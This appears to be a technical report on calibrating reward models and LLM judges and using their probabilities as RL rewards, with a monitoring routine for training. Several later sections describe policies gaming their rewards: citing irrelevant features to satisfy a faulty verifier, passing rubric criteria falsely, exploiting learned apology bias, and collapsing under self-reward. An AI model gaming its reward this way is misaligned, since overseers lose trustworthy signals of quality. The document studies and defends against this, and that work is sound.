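Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. An unacceptable answer scored 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log loss, while one scored 0.999 adds 0.998 and 6.9. The difference can matter in training. Li, Li and colleagues (*Judging with Confidence*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach judge models to state what share of a population would prefer one response to another. They prove that the true share maximises a reward based on either measure, apart from a small limit that keeps the logarithm finite. The Brier version gave more accurate shares for both models they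 trained, and they suggest that the large penalties in the logarithmic version made training unstable.

Many papers report *expected calibration error* (ECE) instead. To compute it, an evaluator sorts responses into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the pass rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of responses in each bin. A scorer that gives every answer the overall pass rate, like the constant 0.7 above, has a perfect ECE of 0.

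The Brier score penalises that scorer because it has three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between scores and pass rates, so lower is better. Resolution is the variance of the pass rate across scores, so it is high when the scorer separates good answers from bad. Uncertainty is the Brier score of the constant scorer. If 70% of answers pass, the constant scorer's Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Suppose another scorer gives half the answers 0.95, of which 90% pass, and the other half 0.55, of which 50% pass. Its ECE is 0.05, which is worse than the constant scorer's 0, but its Brier score is better, at 0.0025 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

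A real judge can have a lower ECE than another and still have a worse Brier score. On Gemma-2-9B, Li and colleagues found that simply rescaling the original judge's probabilities gave an ECE of 0.083, slightly better than the 0.088 of the judge they trained with the Brier reward. But the trained judge's Brier score was 0.095, against 0.122 for the rescaled one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses the three-part split to compare two sources of confidence in reasoning models' answers. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, had almost no reliability error and higher resolution than the confidence the models stated in words. The stated confidence was too high and separated right from wrong answers poorly. Rescaling could fix the overconfidence but not the poor separation.

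Small samples also inflate ECE. If each bin holds 20 labels and about 70% of answers pass, chance alone produces an average gap of roughly 0.08, even for a perfectly calibrated scorer. ECE can jump even when scores barely change. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* where every case scores 0.75 and 75% pass. Lowering the good cases' scores to 0.749 and raising the bad ones' to 0.751 increases the ECE from 0 to about 0.38.

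*Cutoff calibration error* measures how well scores are calibrated for threshold decisions. For every possible interval of scores, it adds up label minus score over the responses in that interval and divides by the total number of responses. The error is the largest of these results in absolute value. It can be estimated reliably from labeled responses because it never requires the pass rate at one exact score. If the error is 0.02, no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores could reduce the average loss from threshold decisions by more than 0.04, on a scale where the harm of accepting a bad response and the harm of rejecting a good one add up to 1.

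### Fitting a correction

The company should draw its labels from the current assistant's answers to current customers, because those are the answers it intends to score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested corrections fitted in one domain and applied in another, using language-model judges' probabilities that an answer was correct in eight domains, from mathematics to summarisation. A common correction called Platt scaling gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected probabilities in 34% of transfers. Fitting the same kind of correction to just 16 labels from the new domain reduced this to 12%.

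Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, did better still. It was harmful in 13% of transfers when fitted elsewhere and 9% when fitted to the 16 new labels, so part of the improvement the paper emphasises, from 34% to 9%, comes from using a simpler correction. With four newer, stronger judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted elsewhere did even worse and was harmful in 55% of transfers, but fitting it to new labels still helped on average.

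Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one input. If s is the scorer's uncorrected probability, the corrected one is

p = σ( a · logit(s) + b )

The company chooses a and b to minimise log loss on its labels. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and b moves all scores up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.9 becomes 0.65 and 0.5 becomes 0.38. Temperature scaling fixes b at 0 and fits only a. If the scorer outputs a raw score r that is compared with a reference response's score r_ref, r − r_ref replaces logit(s).

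One pair of values for a and b can't correct errors that differ between prompts. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, studied this with a judge that ranked documents for search queries and also answered five yes/no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answered the query. The sigmoid of the raw Bradley-Terry score predicted the judge's yes/no answers with an ECE of 0.371. Fitting an offset and a scale for each query, while keeping each question's difficulty the same across queries, reduced the ECE to 0.017. The scales varied about threefold between queries. Subtracting a reference response's score removes the offset but not the scale, so a one-point lead over the reference may still mean more on one prompt than on another.

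*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the pass rate never falls as the score rises, so the curve need not be S-shaped. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, using an algorithm that replaces neighbouring values with their average when they are out of order. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which uses the algorithm to edit scores for robot tasks, gives the example of 1, 3, 2, 5. The 3 and the 2 are out of order, so the result is 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5. For answers sorted by score and labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the algorithm gives pass rates of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

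Isotonic regression is risky with few labels. In that example, the two highest-scoring answers passed, so it gives such answers a probability of 1, and a single later failure would make the log loss infinite. With more data, isotonic regression is safer. Rossellini and colleagues prove an upper bound on its cutoff calibration error for any finite number of labels. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, and they construct a case where it stays wrong with any number of labels because the true relationship isn't S-shaped. Platt scaling also needs a reasonable sample. Afrin and Shihab fitted it to 24 labels per domain, and in a fifth of cases a fell almost to 0, which gave every answer nearly the same probability.

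A rough rule is to use temperature scaling with a few dozen labels, Platt scaling with a few hundred, and isotonic regression with a thousand or more. Beta calibration falls between the last two. It gives log s and log(1 − s) separate weights, so it can correct high scores more strongly than low ones. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses it to combine many judges, and found that keeping only the five most accurate judges made the calibrated probabilities worse on all four benchmarks tested. Even a reliably wrong judge is informative once labels show that it is wrong, because the correction can reverse its vote.

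The correction may also need inputs other than the score. If a judge favours long answers, a short answer and a long one that both score 0.8 can differ in how likely they are to be acceptable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) therefore offers a version of isotonic regression that accounts for response length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) similarly includes possible sources of disagreement between people and the judge when predicting human ratings. Its method doesn't retrain the judge, so it works even when the judge is available only through a provider's interface.

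### Testing the correction

The test needs different prompts from those used for fitting, because answers to the same prompt share its difficulties. The company should report the Brier score and log loss beside those of the constant scorer, with intervals from resampling whole prompts. It should also state where it clips probabilities before taking logarithms, because the limit affects the log loss. A failure scored as certain to pass adds 13.8 to the log loss if the limit is one in a million, as in Afrin and Shihab, and 6.9 if it is one in a thousand, as in Li.

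Near a threshold, the company can check the scores by counting how many answers pass. If 80 of 100 answers scored about 0.8 pass, the 95% interval for the pass rate is roughly 0.72 to 0.88, and halving its width takes 400 labels instead of 100. Failures too rare to appear among a few hundred labels need a different approach, and the labels go out of date as training changes the policy.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to prove from labels that an old correction had failed, meaning that its error exceeded 0.10. Even with 1,024 labels from the new domain, their test detected only 13% of the failures. Since as few as sixteen labels can improve a correction, most of a small labeling budget should go to fitting rather than to testing the old correction.

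A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one test, Platt scaling fitted on other domains pushed many scores below a fixed threshold of 0.5. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 on the study's scale. The company should also count the false acceptances and needless refusals at the threshold it plans to use.

A confidence interval for an acceptance rate has to include the uncertainty from correcting the judge's scores. Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repetitions, and none contained the true value. Correcting the scores and allowing for uncertainty in the correction raised that share to about 95%. When only 5% of responses had labels, the correction's uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance, so scoring more responses with the judge would hardly have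 narrowed the interval.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Sometimes only the overall pass rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.8 was right when half of the assistant's answers passed, and after a change in the mix of questions only a fifth pass. Bayes' rule adjusts the odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The base rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so its odds have fallen from 1 to 0.25. The new odds are therefore 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5. Likewise, 0.9 becomes 0.69 and 0.5 becomes 0.2. This correction, like the one for rebalanced labels, shifts every logit by a constant (−1.39 in this case), so it is Platt scaling with a = 1.

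The new base rate comes from a sample, so it is uncertain. With 100 labels and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. An estimate of 16% would turn the 0.8 into 0.43, and 24% would turn it into 0.56.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of acceptable and unacceptable answers have changed, and that scores within each group are distributed as before. This is plausible if the assistant makes the same kinds of mistakes more often, but wrong if the company changes its refund terms and some previously correct answers become incorrect. Those answers still get high scores because they look the same as before, and lowering every score by the same amount can't separate them from the acceptable ones.

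Afrin and Shihab tested both situations. In simulated data that met the assumption, correcting with the known base rates lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173, while estimating the new rate from unlabelled scores instead lowered it only to 0.214. On real changes of domain, the version that used unlabelled scores was the only method with a worse average Brier score than the uncorrected probabilities.

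A similar correction applies to judges that output only pass or fail. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to estimate how often the judge passes good responses (its sensitivity) and fails bad ones (its specificity). If these are 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge passes 62% of responses, the true acceptance rate θ satisfies 0.62 = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ), which gives 60%. The correction still works for a new mix of good and bad responses as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change.

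### Calibration without an answer key

Most calibration studies use tasks with known answers. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares 14 models on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, using the probability each model gave to each of four responses being the best. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Calibration on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to calibration on another, and the support company has no answer key for its refund answers.

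The best evidence from people comes from Schmidt and colleagues, whose 46 paid annotators gave 7,080 grades without seeing the scores. The calibrated score was a weighted average of the probabilities of passing the five yes/no questions. It predicted how often an annotator would rate a document useful or better, with an ECE of 0.054 (95% interval 0.042 to 0.071). Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. This strongly supports fitting an offset and scale to each prompt. However, the annotators graded retrieved documents instead of a model's own responses, and most of the documents came from cases chosen because two evaluation measures disagreed, so the ECE may differ on an ordinary sample.

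For chatbot responses, the labels usually come from other models. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote while playing randomly chosen personas, and measured calibration against those votes. On human data, they reported only how often the judge agreed with the majority of three people, which was about 73% for the Gemma model trained with the Brier reward. Landesberg and Narayan treated GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. Their correction, fitted on one policy, passed a check of its average error on three others but overrated a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31. A sample of GPT-5 labels was enough to detect that failure, but would miss any error the judge shares with GPT-5.

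Labels based on users' reactions are closer to real use. Peng and colleagues tested whether *WildReward*'s scores were comparable across prompts, using 948 conversations in which a language model had classified each user's reply as positive or negative. *WildReward* was better than models trained on comparisons at giving higher scores to the responses that users liked. But this test depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.2 to each one would not change the result. The study's calibration test, which gave an ECE of 2.8% after Platt scaling, was about which of two responses was better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* comes closer to testing absolute quality because it compares bad, normal and good bands with labels that GPT-4o and people verified, but the benchmark was built from preferred and rejected responses.

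Human labels have limits too. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated forecasters' written reasoning from 1 to 5. The average correlation between pairs of raters was a modest 0.33, and it fell to 0.15 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Raters still gave the same yes/no verdict 68.6% of the time, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance.

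Such low agreement limits how well any scorer can do. If raters are interchangeable, the correlation between two raters' yes/no labels is the share of the labels' variance that comes from differences between responses. With a correlation of 0.15 and a 70% acceptance rate, even a scorer that gave the exact share of raters who would accept each response could lower the Brier score only from 0.21 to about 0.18. A score of 0.18 would be excellent on this task but poor on one where raters always agree. The company can work out this limit by having two people label some of the same responses before it concludes that the scorer is at fault.

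Calibration to human labels establishes how often similar raters with the same information would accept a response. If the raters can't see the payment record, a well-calibrated reward model may give 0.9 to a confident, polite answer with the wrong refund date. The company can use a stronger model's labels to help fit the curve, but it needs to test the curve against verdicts from staff who have checked the record.

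## Keeping the probability accurate while the policy changes

Suppose the company checks a random sample of the support assistant's answers that scored 0.8 and finds that 80% are acceptable. It then starts sending customers the best of several drafts and trains the assistant to write answers that score higher. Both steps change which answers score 0.8, so the percentage of them that are acceptable can change even though the scorer hasn't.

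### Picking the top draft

If the score is calibrated within each prompt, it stays calibrated when the company picks the highest-scoring draft. Suppose the assistant samples N drafts independently for one message x. Let sᵢ be the score of draft i, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the draft is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Calibration within the prompt means

P(Aᵢ = 1 | sᵢ, x) = sᵢ

Because the drafts are independent, the other scores add no information about draft i:

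P(Aᵢ = 1 | s₁, …, s_N, x) = sᵢ

The scores alone determine which draft wins, apart from a coin toss to break ties. Once we know all the scores, learning that draft i won therefore tells us nothing more about whether it is acceptable. If w is the winning draft, then

P(A_w = 1 | s₁, …, s_N, x) = s_w

Averaging over every case in which the winner scores 0.8 gives an acceptance rate of 80%.

The same argument applies to any selection rule that depends only on the scores, such as sending the first draft above 0.75. It also implies that extra drafts can't lower the acceptance rate, because the chosen draft's chance of being acceptable equals its score, and the highest score can't fall as N grows. The argument doesn't apply to an assistant that revises each draft after seeing the last one's score, because those drafts aren't independent samples.

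This is consistent with *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. That result concerns unbiased estimates, which are right on average for any given true value. Estimates are calibrated if the options given the same estimate have true values that average out to it. Suppose every draft has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable and the scorer gives it 0.3 or 0.7 at random. The scores are unbiased, but only half of the drafts scored 0.7 are acceptable, and the highest score among several drafts is nearly always 0.7. The paper's remedy is a Bayesian estimate, which pulls noisy values towards the average. Here it would give every draft 0.5, which is calibrated.

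For normally distributed errors, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the disappointment. Leaving aside errors that all candidates share, the winner's estimate is too high by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ_N

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. With 16 candidates, κ is about 1.77. If σ is 0.1 and h² is 0.6, the winner's estimate is about 0.07 too high.

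Calibration on average does not provide this protection. Suppose half of the company's messages are simple questions and half are disputes, and the scorer gives every draft either 0.8 or 0.2.

| | Simple questions | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts scored 0.8 | 90% | 10% |
| Acceptable, of those scored 0.8 | 85% | 35% |
| Drafts scored 0.2 | 10% | 90% |
| Acceptable, of those scored 0.2 | 65% | 15% |

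With one draft per message, the scorer is perfectly calibrated on average, since 80% of the drafts scored 0.8 are acceptable and 20% of those scored 0.2 are. When the best of four drafts is chosen, 72% of the winners scored 0.8 are acceptable, falling to 63% with 16 drafts and 60% with 64. Most simple questions already had a draft scored 0.8 when there was only one, so the additional winners with that score come mainly from disputes, where 0.8 is too high. Sampling more drafts still helps, because the scorer ranks drafts correctly within each kind of message. With 16 drafts, the acceptance rate on disputes rises from 17% to 31%, but the scores imply a much larger improvement.

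Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, 2026) found the same problem in a simulation of matching refugees to cities. They built the data so that no assignment method could beat random assignment, yet standard models predicted employment gains of around 60%. They also show that a model can make such errors even if it is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. The optimiser tends to choose assignments that the model overrates, and those assignments count for little in a test on past assignments.

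Good results with a few drafts also don't guarantee good results with many, because small samples rarely include the highest scores. In one experiment by Gui and colleagues, a reward model scored answers to maths problems from the answers alone. The accuracy of its picks peaked at four samples and was six percentage points lower at 256. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when the model was also given the problem, or even a placeholder for it, so the unfamiliar input format probably caused the drop.

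### How training changes what a score means

In theory, training preserves calibration within each prompt too. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights a response with score s by exp(s/β). Responses to the same prompt with the same score therefore get the same factor, so the share of them that is acceptable doesn't change.

Calibration on average also fails here. In the example above, training with β = 0.2 multiplies the probability of a draft scored 0.8, relative to one scored 0.2, by about 20. The share of dispute answers scored 0.8 rises from 10% to 69%. Across both kinds of message, only 65% of answers scored 0.8 are now acceptable.

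Real training also departs from this ideal because a neural network learns habits that spread to many answers, rather than adjusting each answer separately. Suppose an opening apology raises an answer's score by more than it raises its chance of being acceptable. If the original assistant rarely apologised, apologetic answers had little influence on the calibration. As training makes apologies more common, answers scored 0.8 become less likely to be acceptable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

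More data from the original policy may not keep the probability accurate. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted to that policy's answers gives inconsistent estimates after the policy's first update, even with unlimited data. The paper corrects the reward model for the current policy without collecting new data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead lets the reward model adapt to the policy's internal activations as they change. A company can't use either method to learn what share of its current answers meets its standard, because old comparisons contain no information about that standard.

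### A calibrated judge tested during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the most direct test of a calibrated reward during training. They work for FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested. The judge is a language model with 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. For each solution to a maths problem, it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. The researchers asked the question with the options in each order and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second option.

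They then fitted the two parameters of Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled solutions written by four other models. The abstract mentions about a hundred labels, but the training runs used this larger set. The fit lowers an uncorrected 0.9 to 0.85 and 0.5 to 0.36. They froze it before training, so the experiment tests whether it stays accurate for a different policy that keeps changing.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each of 100 steps, it wrote eight solutions to each of 32 problems, and training reinforced those that scored above the average for their problem. The researchers repeated the run with four rewards, keeping everything else the same. One control used the answer key. Another gave 0 or 1 at random, to measure how much accuracy would rise without information about correctness. This control matters because *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026),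 a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, reports a case in which random rewards raised a related model's accuracy by 21 points.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary language-model judge | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training on FuturixAI's judge worked about as well as training on the answer key; the 95% interval for the difference was −1.75 to +1.50 points. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. Training on a random reward produced no gain distinguishable from zero, so the improvement came from the information in the judge's scores.

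The ordinary judge used the same underlying language model without the added layer, and the researchers calibrated it on the same labels. Each judge scored 25,600 solutions during its own run. The expected calibration error was 0.074 for FuturixAI's judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one, and the Brier scores were 0.077 and 0.106. The trained policies' accuracy differed by 1.3 points, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.1, so the difference may be due to chance. FuturixAI's judge was also better at ranking solutions. When only one of the eight was correct, it ranked that solution first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. The experiment therefore shows that the calibrated reward works, but it doesn't show that better calibration produces a better policy.

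The mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. A policy that was learning to exploit the judge would have pushed the mean reward up relative to its accuracy. Solutions to test problems became about a quarter longer for both this policy and the one trained on the answer key, so the added length isn't a sign of exploitation.

The calibration was worse on hard problems. In a second experiment, the researchers trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge's mean probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. Only 9–10% of wrong solutions got a probability above 0.5, and this share didn't grow during training, so the judge was probably miscalibrated for these problems from the start. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, against 75.3% for one trained on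 the answer key, a difference within the noise.

A change in the base rate could explain both errors. About 36% of the solutions used for calibration were correct. The policy's solutions were correct more often than that on the full training set, where the judge's scores were too low, and less often on the hard problems, where the scores were too high. The base-rate correction described earlier would lower a score of 0.5 to 0.27 if the base rate were 17%.

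In the hard-problem run, the reward also included partial credit for the steps before the first error, which the judge located. To check those locations, the researchers had the starting policy continue failed solutions from just before and just after the step the judge picked. It reached the correct answer 13% of the time from before the step and 7% from after it. With a randomly chosen step, the two rates did not differ. Adding this partial credit to the answer key gave the highest MATH500 score of the hard-problem runs, 75.7%, but the advantage over the answer key alone was well within the noise.

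The maths calibration also transferred poorly to code. Before correction, only 74% of the programs that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87% of the maths solutions scored above 0.9. After the maths correction, the calibration error on code was 0.142, and refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced it to 0.090. A judge that reads a program without running it can easily miss a rare input that makes the program fail, and recalibration doesn't help the judge find such inputs.

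Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons. The sigmoid of its raw score averaged 0.90 on a set of answers, 47% of which were correct. This error is expected when the comparisons don't determine the score's zero point.

The training results come from one random seed, one small policy and one judge about 15 times the policy's size, on problems with checkable answers. A strong judge may simply be good at teaching a weak policy. The company's refund answers have no answer key, so the study is only indirect evidence about them.

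### When rewards and quality diverge

Not every judge's gap stays as steady as the one in that experiment. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why access-control rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which features of the request mattered. One faulty reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalise irrelevant ones. By the end of training, this reward averaged 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871.

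Rewards that were wrong about the overall level of the probabilities did much less harm than rewards that ranked the explanations in the wrong order. Another faulty reward, computed with one access rule missing, underrated the explanations by more than 0.3. The two policies trained on it still reached 0.875 and 0.840, against 0.838 and 0.905 for the two trained on the exact reward. For the same amount of ranking error, rewards that overrated the explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Overrating was also more harmful in a second implementation, but the estimate of the ratio there was very uncertain. The difference makes sense because training reinforces a bad habit that the reward overrates, while underrating good responses mostly slows learning.

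As training continues, a weak judge's mistakes can also make up more of the apparent progress. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they used three stronger models to recheck the criteria that the answers to 300 prompts had newly passed. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Some increase is natural, because false passes make up more of the new ones as real improvements run out. But with a stronger judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

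But errors don't always grow. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, faulty tests kept passing some wrong programs, but the amount of wrongly rewarded output didn't increase over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends mainly on whether the policy can find and repeat the mistake. The danger is greatest when the policy supplies its own reward. One run rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the policy's own answers. The accuracy of the rewards fell from 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

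If the policy is also the judge, as in DeepSeek's V4, training the policy also changes the judge. The evidence that this harms calibration is weak. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong answers. Its calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance.

### A monitoring routine

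The company can track the mean score minus the measured acceptance rate. When acceptable means correct, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls this difference the reward-correctness gap. The acceptance labels must come from the current policy's answers. Errors can cancel out in the average, so the company also needs to check the highest scores and the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

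| Check | Answers to label | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | 200 random answers, one per prompt | Mean score differs from the acceptance rate by more than 0.055 |
| High scores | 100 answers scored about 0.9 | Acceptance rate below 0.84 |
| Ranking | Four answers to each of 50 prompts | The top-scored answer is acceptable no more often than the average of the four |

Staff should label the answers without seeing the scores. If the company sends the best of 16 drafts, it should also label a sample of the selected drafts, because those are what customers receive.

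The limit of 0.055 is a statistical rule of thumb, and none of these studies tested a particular limit. If the standard deviation of the difference between score and label is about 0.4, the average over 200 answers has a standard error of 0.028. A perfectly calibrated scorer would then exceed the limit in about one check in 20. The check would detect a true gap of 0.11, as on the hard maths problems, about 97% of the time, but a gap of 0.05 less than half the time. With 400 labels, the limit can fall to 0.04. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 40%, so the company should confirm an alarm with a second sample before it interrupts training.

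Mahmoud and colleagues' interval of 25 steps is a reasonable starting point. In studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, policies began to exploit biases planted in a judge after 68 to 478 steps, and some runs settled into empty answers within about 170 steps. Frequent checks by staff would be expensive, so a stronger model can do the regular ones, with staff labelling answers at the start, after an alarm and before release. A higher learning rate changes the policy more in the same number of steps, so the company should also run a check whenever the KL divergence from the last checked policy has grown substantially.

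Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that needs no labels. They gave the policy the grading criteria, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the criteria. This likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

If the scores are too high, the company should pause training and refit the correction on new labels. A steady underestimate is less urgent for training, but it still causes a fixed threshold to reject good answers. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates in a similar way, but to decide how many responses to sample for each problem. It generates new responses from the current policy at regular intervals, because thresholds based on the starting policy would become outdated. The method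 needed 49–70% fewer samples in training for the same accuracy, but the problems had answer keys or tests, so labels were easy to obtain.

### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibrating from the score alone can't separate two answers with the same score. Suppose plain answers scored 0.8 are acceptable 85% of the time and apologetic ones 35% of the time, and training makes the two equally common at that score. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 makes the average right, but both kinds still get the same reward. The company has to retrain the scorer on labelled examples of both kinds, or make the correction account for apologies as well as the score.

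It also can't help when every answer gets the same score. Arunkumar and colleagues tested one reward that checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Nearly every explanation soon passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

A perfectly calibrated probability of meeting the criteria is still the wrong reward if the criteria omit something important. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, other models preferred the trained policy to the original only when they graded against the criteria. Without the criteria, they preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

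Recalibration doesn't remove habits the policy has already learned. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which replacing the faulty reward with a fully reliable one at every second step prevented a collapse in accuracy, but the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty reward favoured. If a check finds that such a habit has spread, the company may have to go back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and fix the scorer before training again.

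## Turning the probability into a training reward

The support company can now estimate the probability p that an answer is fit to send, and it must choose a reward for training to maximise. It could use p, the logarithm of p, or the logit of p, which is the raw score minus the bar. All three rank the answers to a message in the same order, so without a KL penalty they would lead to the same ideal policy, which always gives the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy would collapse in this way even with a perfect reward. With a KL penalty, the spacing between rewards also matters, so the three rewards lead to different policies.

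### The policy each reward leads to

Putting each reward into the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives, with ∝ for "proportional to",

logit p:  π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β)

log p:  π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · p^(1/β)

p:  π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(p/β)

If the bar is a reference response, the logit of p is r − r_ref. The reference score cancels, as the prompt offset does, so training on the logit is equivalent to training on the raw score.

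Suppose answers A, B and C have acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the starting policy produces them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal policies are as follows.

| Reward | A | B | C | Acceptance rate | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 20% | 50% | 30% | 51% | 0 |
| Logit p | 70% | 29% | 1% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Log p | 35% | 59% | 6% | 68% | 0.20 |
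| p | 28% | 53% | 19% | 59% | 0.04 |

The logit looks best here only because the same β constrains it less than it constrains the other rewards. A fair comparison adjusts β for each reward until the trained policies are equally far from the starting policy.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a family that includes two of these rewards. Its members apply an increasing function to the probability that a response beats a comparison response, then maximise the average under a KL penalty. Using the logit gives standard training on a Bradley-Terry reward, while leaving the probability unchanged gives identity policy optimisation (IPO). According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in 2023 partly because training on preferences without a separate reward model can converge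 to a policy that always gives the same answer. This can happen when A wins every comparison with B in the data. A's estimated chance of winning is then 1 and the logit is infinite, so no penalty is strong enough to keep the policy from always choosing A over B. Training on p avoids this because of the exp(1/β) limit described earlier.

### Log p and conditioning on acceptance

Training on log p with β = 1 gives the distribution of the starting policy's accepted responses. Suppose the starting policy writes a response and a rater accepts it with probability p. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted response is y is

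P(y | accepted, x) = π₀(y|x) · p(x,y) / Σ π₀(y′|x) · p(x,y′)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. This is the log p policy above with β = 1. Wang and colleagues start from this distribution as the goal of training and work backwards to log p as the reward that produces it. With a reference response as the bar, their reward is log σ(r − r_ref).

A company could get the same distribution without training, by drawing answers and discarding the ones that staff reject. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 would be A, 500 B and 300 C, and staff would accept 180, 300 and 30 of them. The 510 accepted answers are 35% A, 59% B and 6% C, as in the table. Staff would accept only 68% of the trained policy's answers, however, because the policy reproduces the mix of accepted answers but its own answers aren't screened. For example, staff would still reject 40% of its B answers.

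This gap disappears if every p is 0 or 1. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. Conditioning removes every response that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so the system keeps its variety. Training on p would make cursing rarer but wouldn't eliminate it. A system that swears half the time before training would still swear 27% of the time afterward at β = 1, though almost never at β = 0.1.

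At other penalty strengths β, the log p policy weights each response by p^(1/β). When 1/β is a whole number, this is the probability that 1/β independent raters would all accept the response. Wang and colleagues used penalties from about 0.02 to 0.14 in their helpfulness runs, and a penalty of 0.02 corresponds to 50 raters. A response with p = 0.99 has a 61% chance of being accepted by all 50, but one with p = 0.9 has only a 0.5% chance. A weak penalty therefore holds responses to a much stricter standard than the one the company wrote down.

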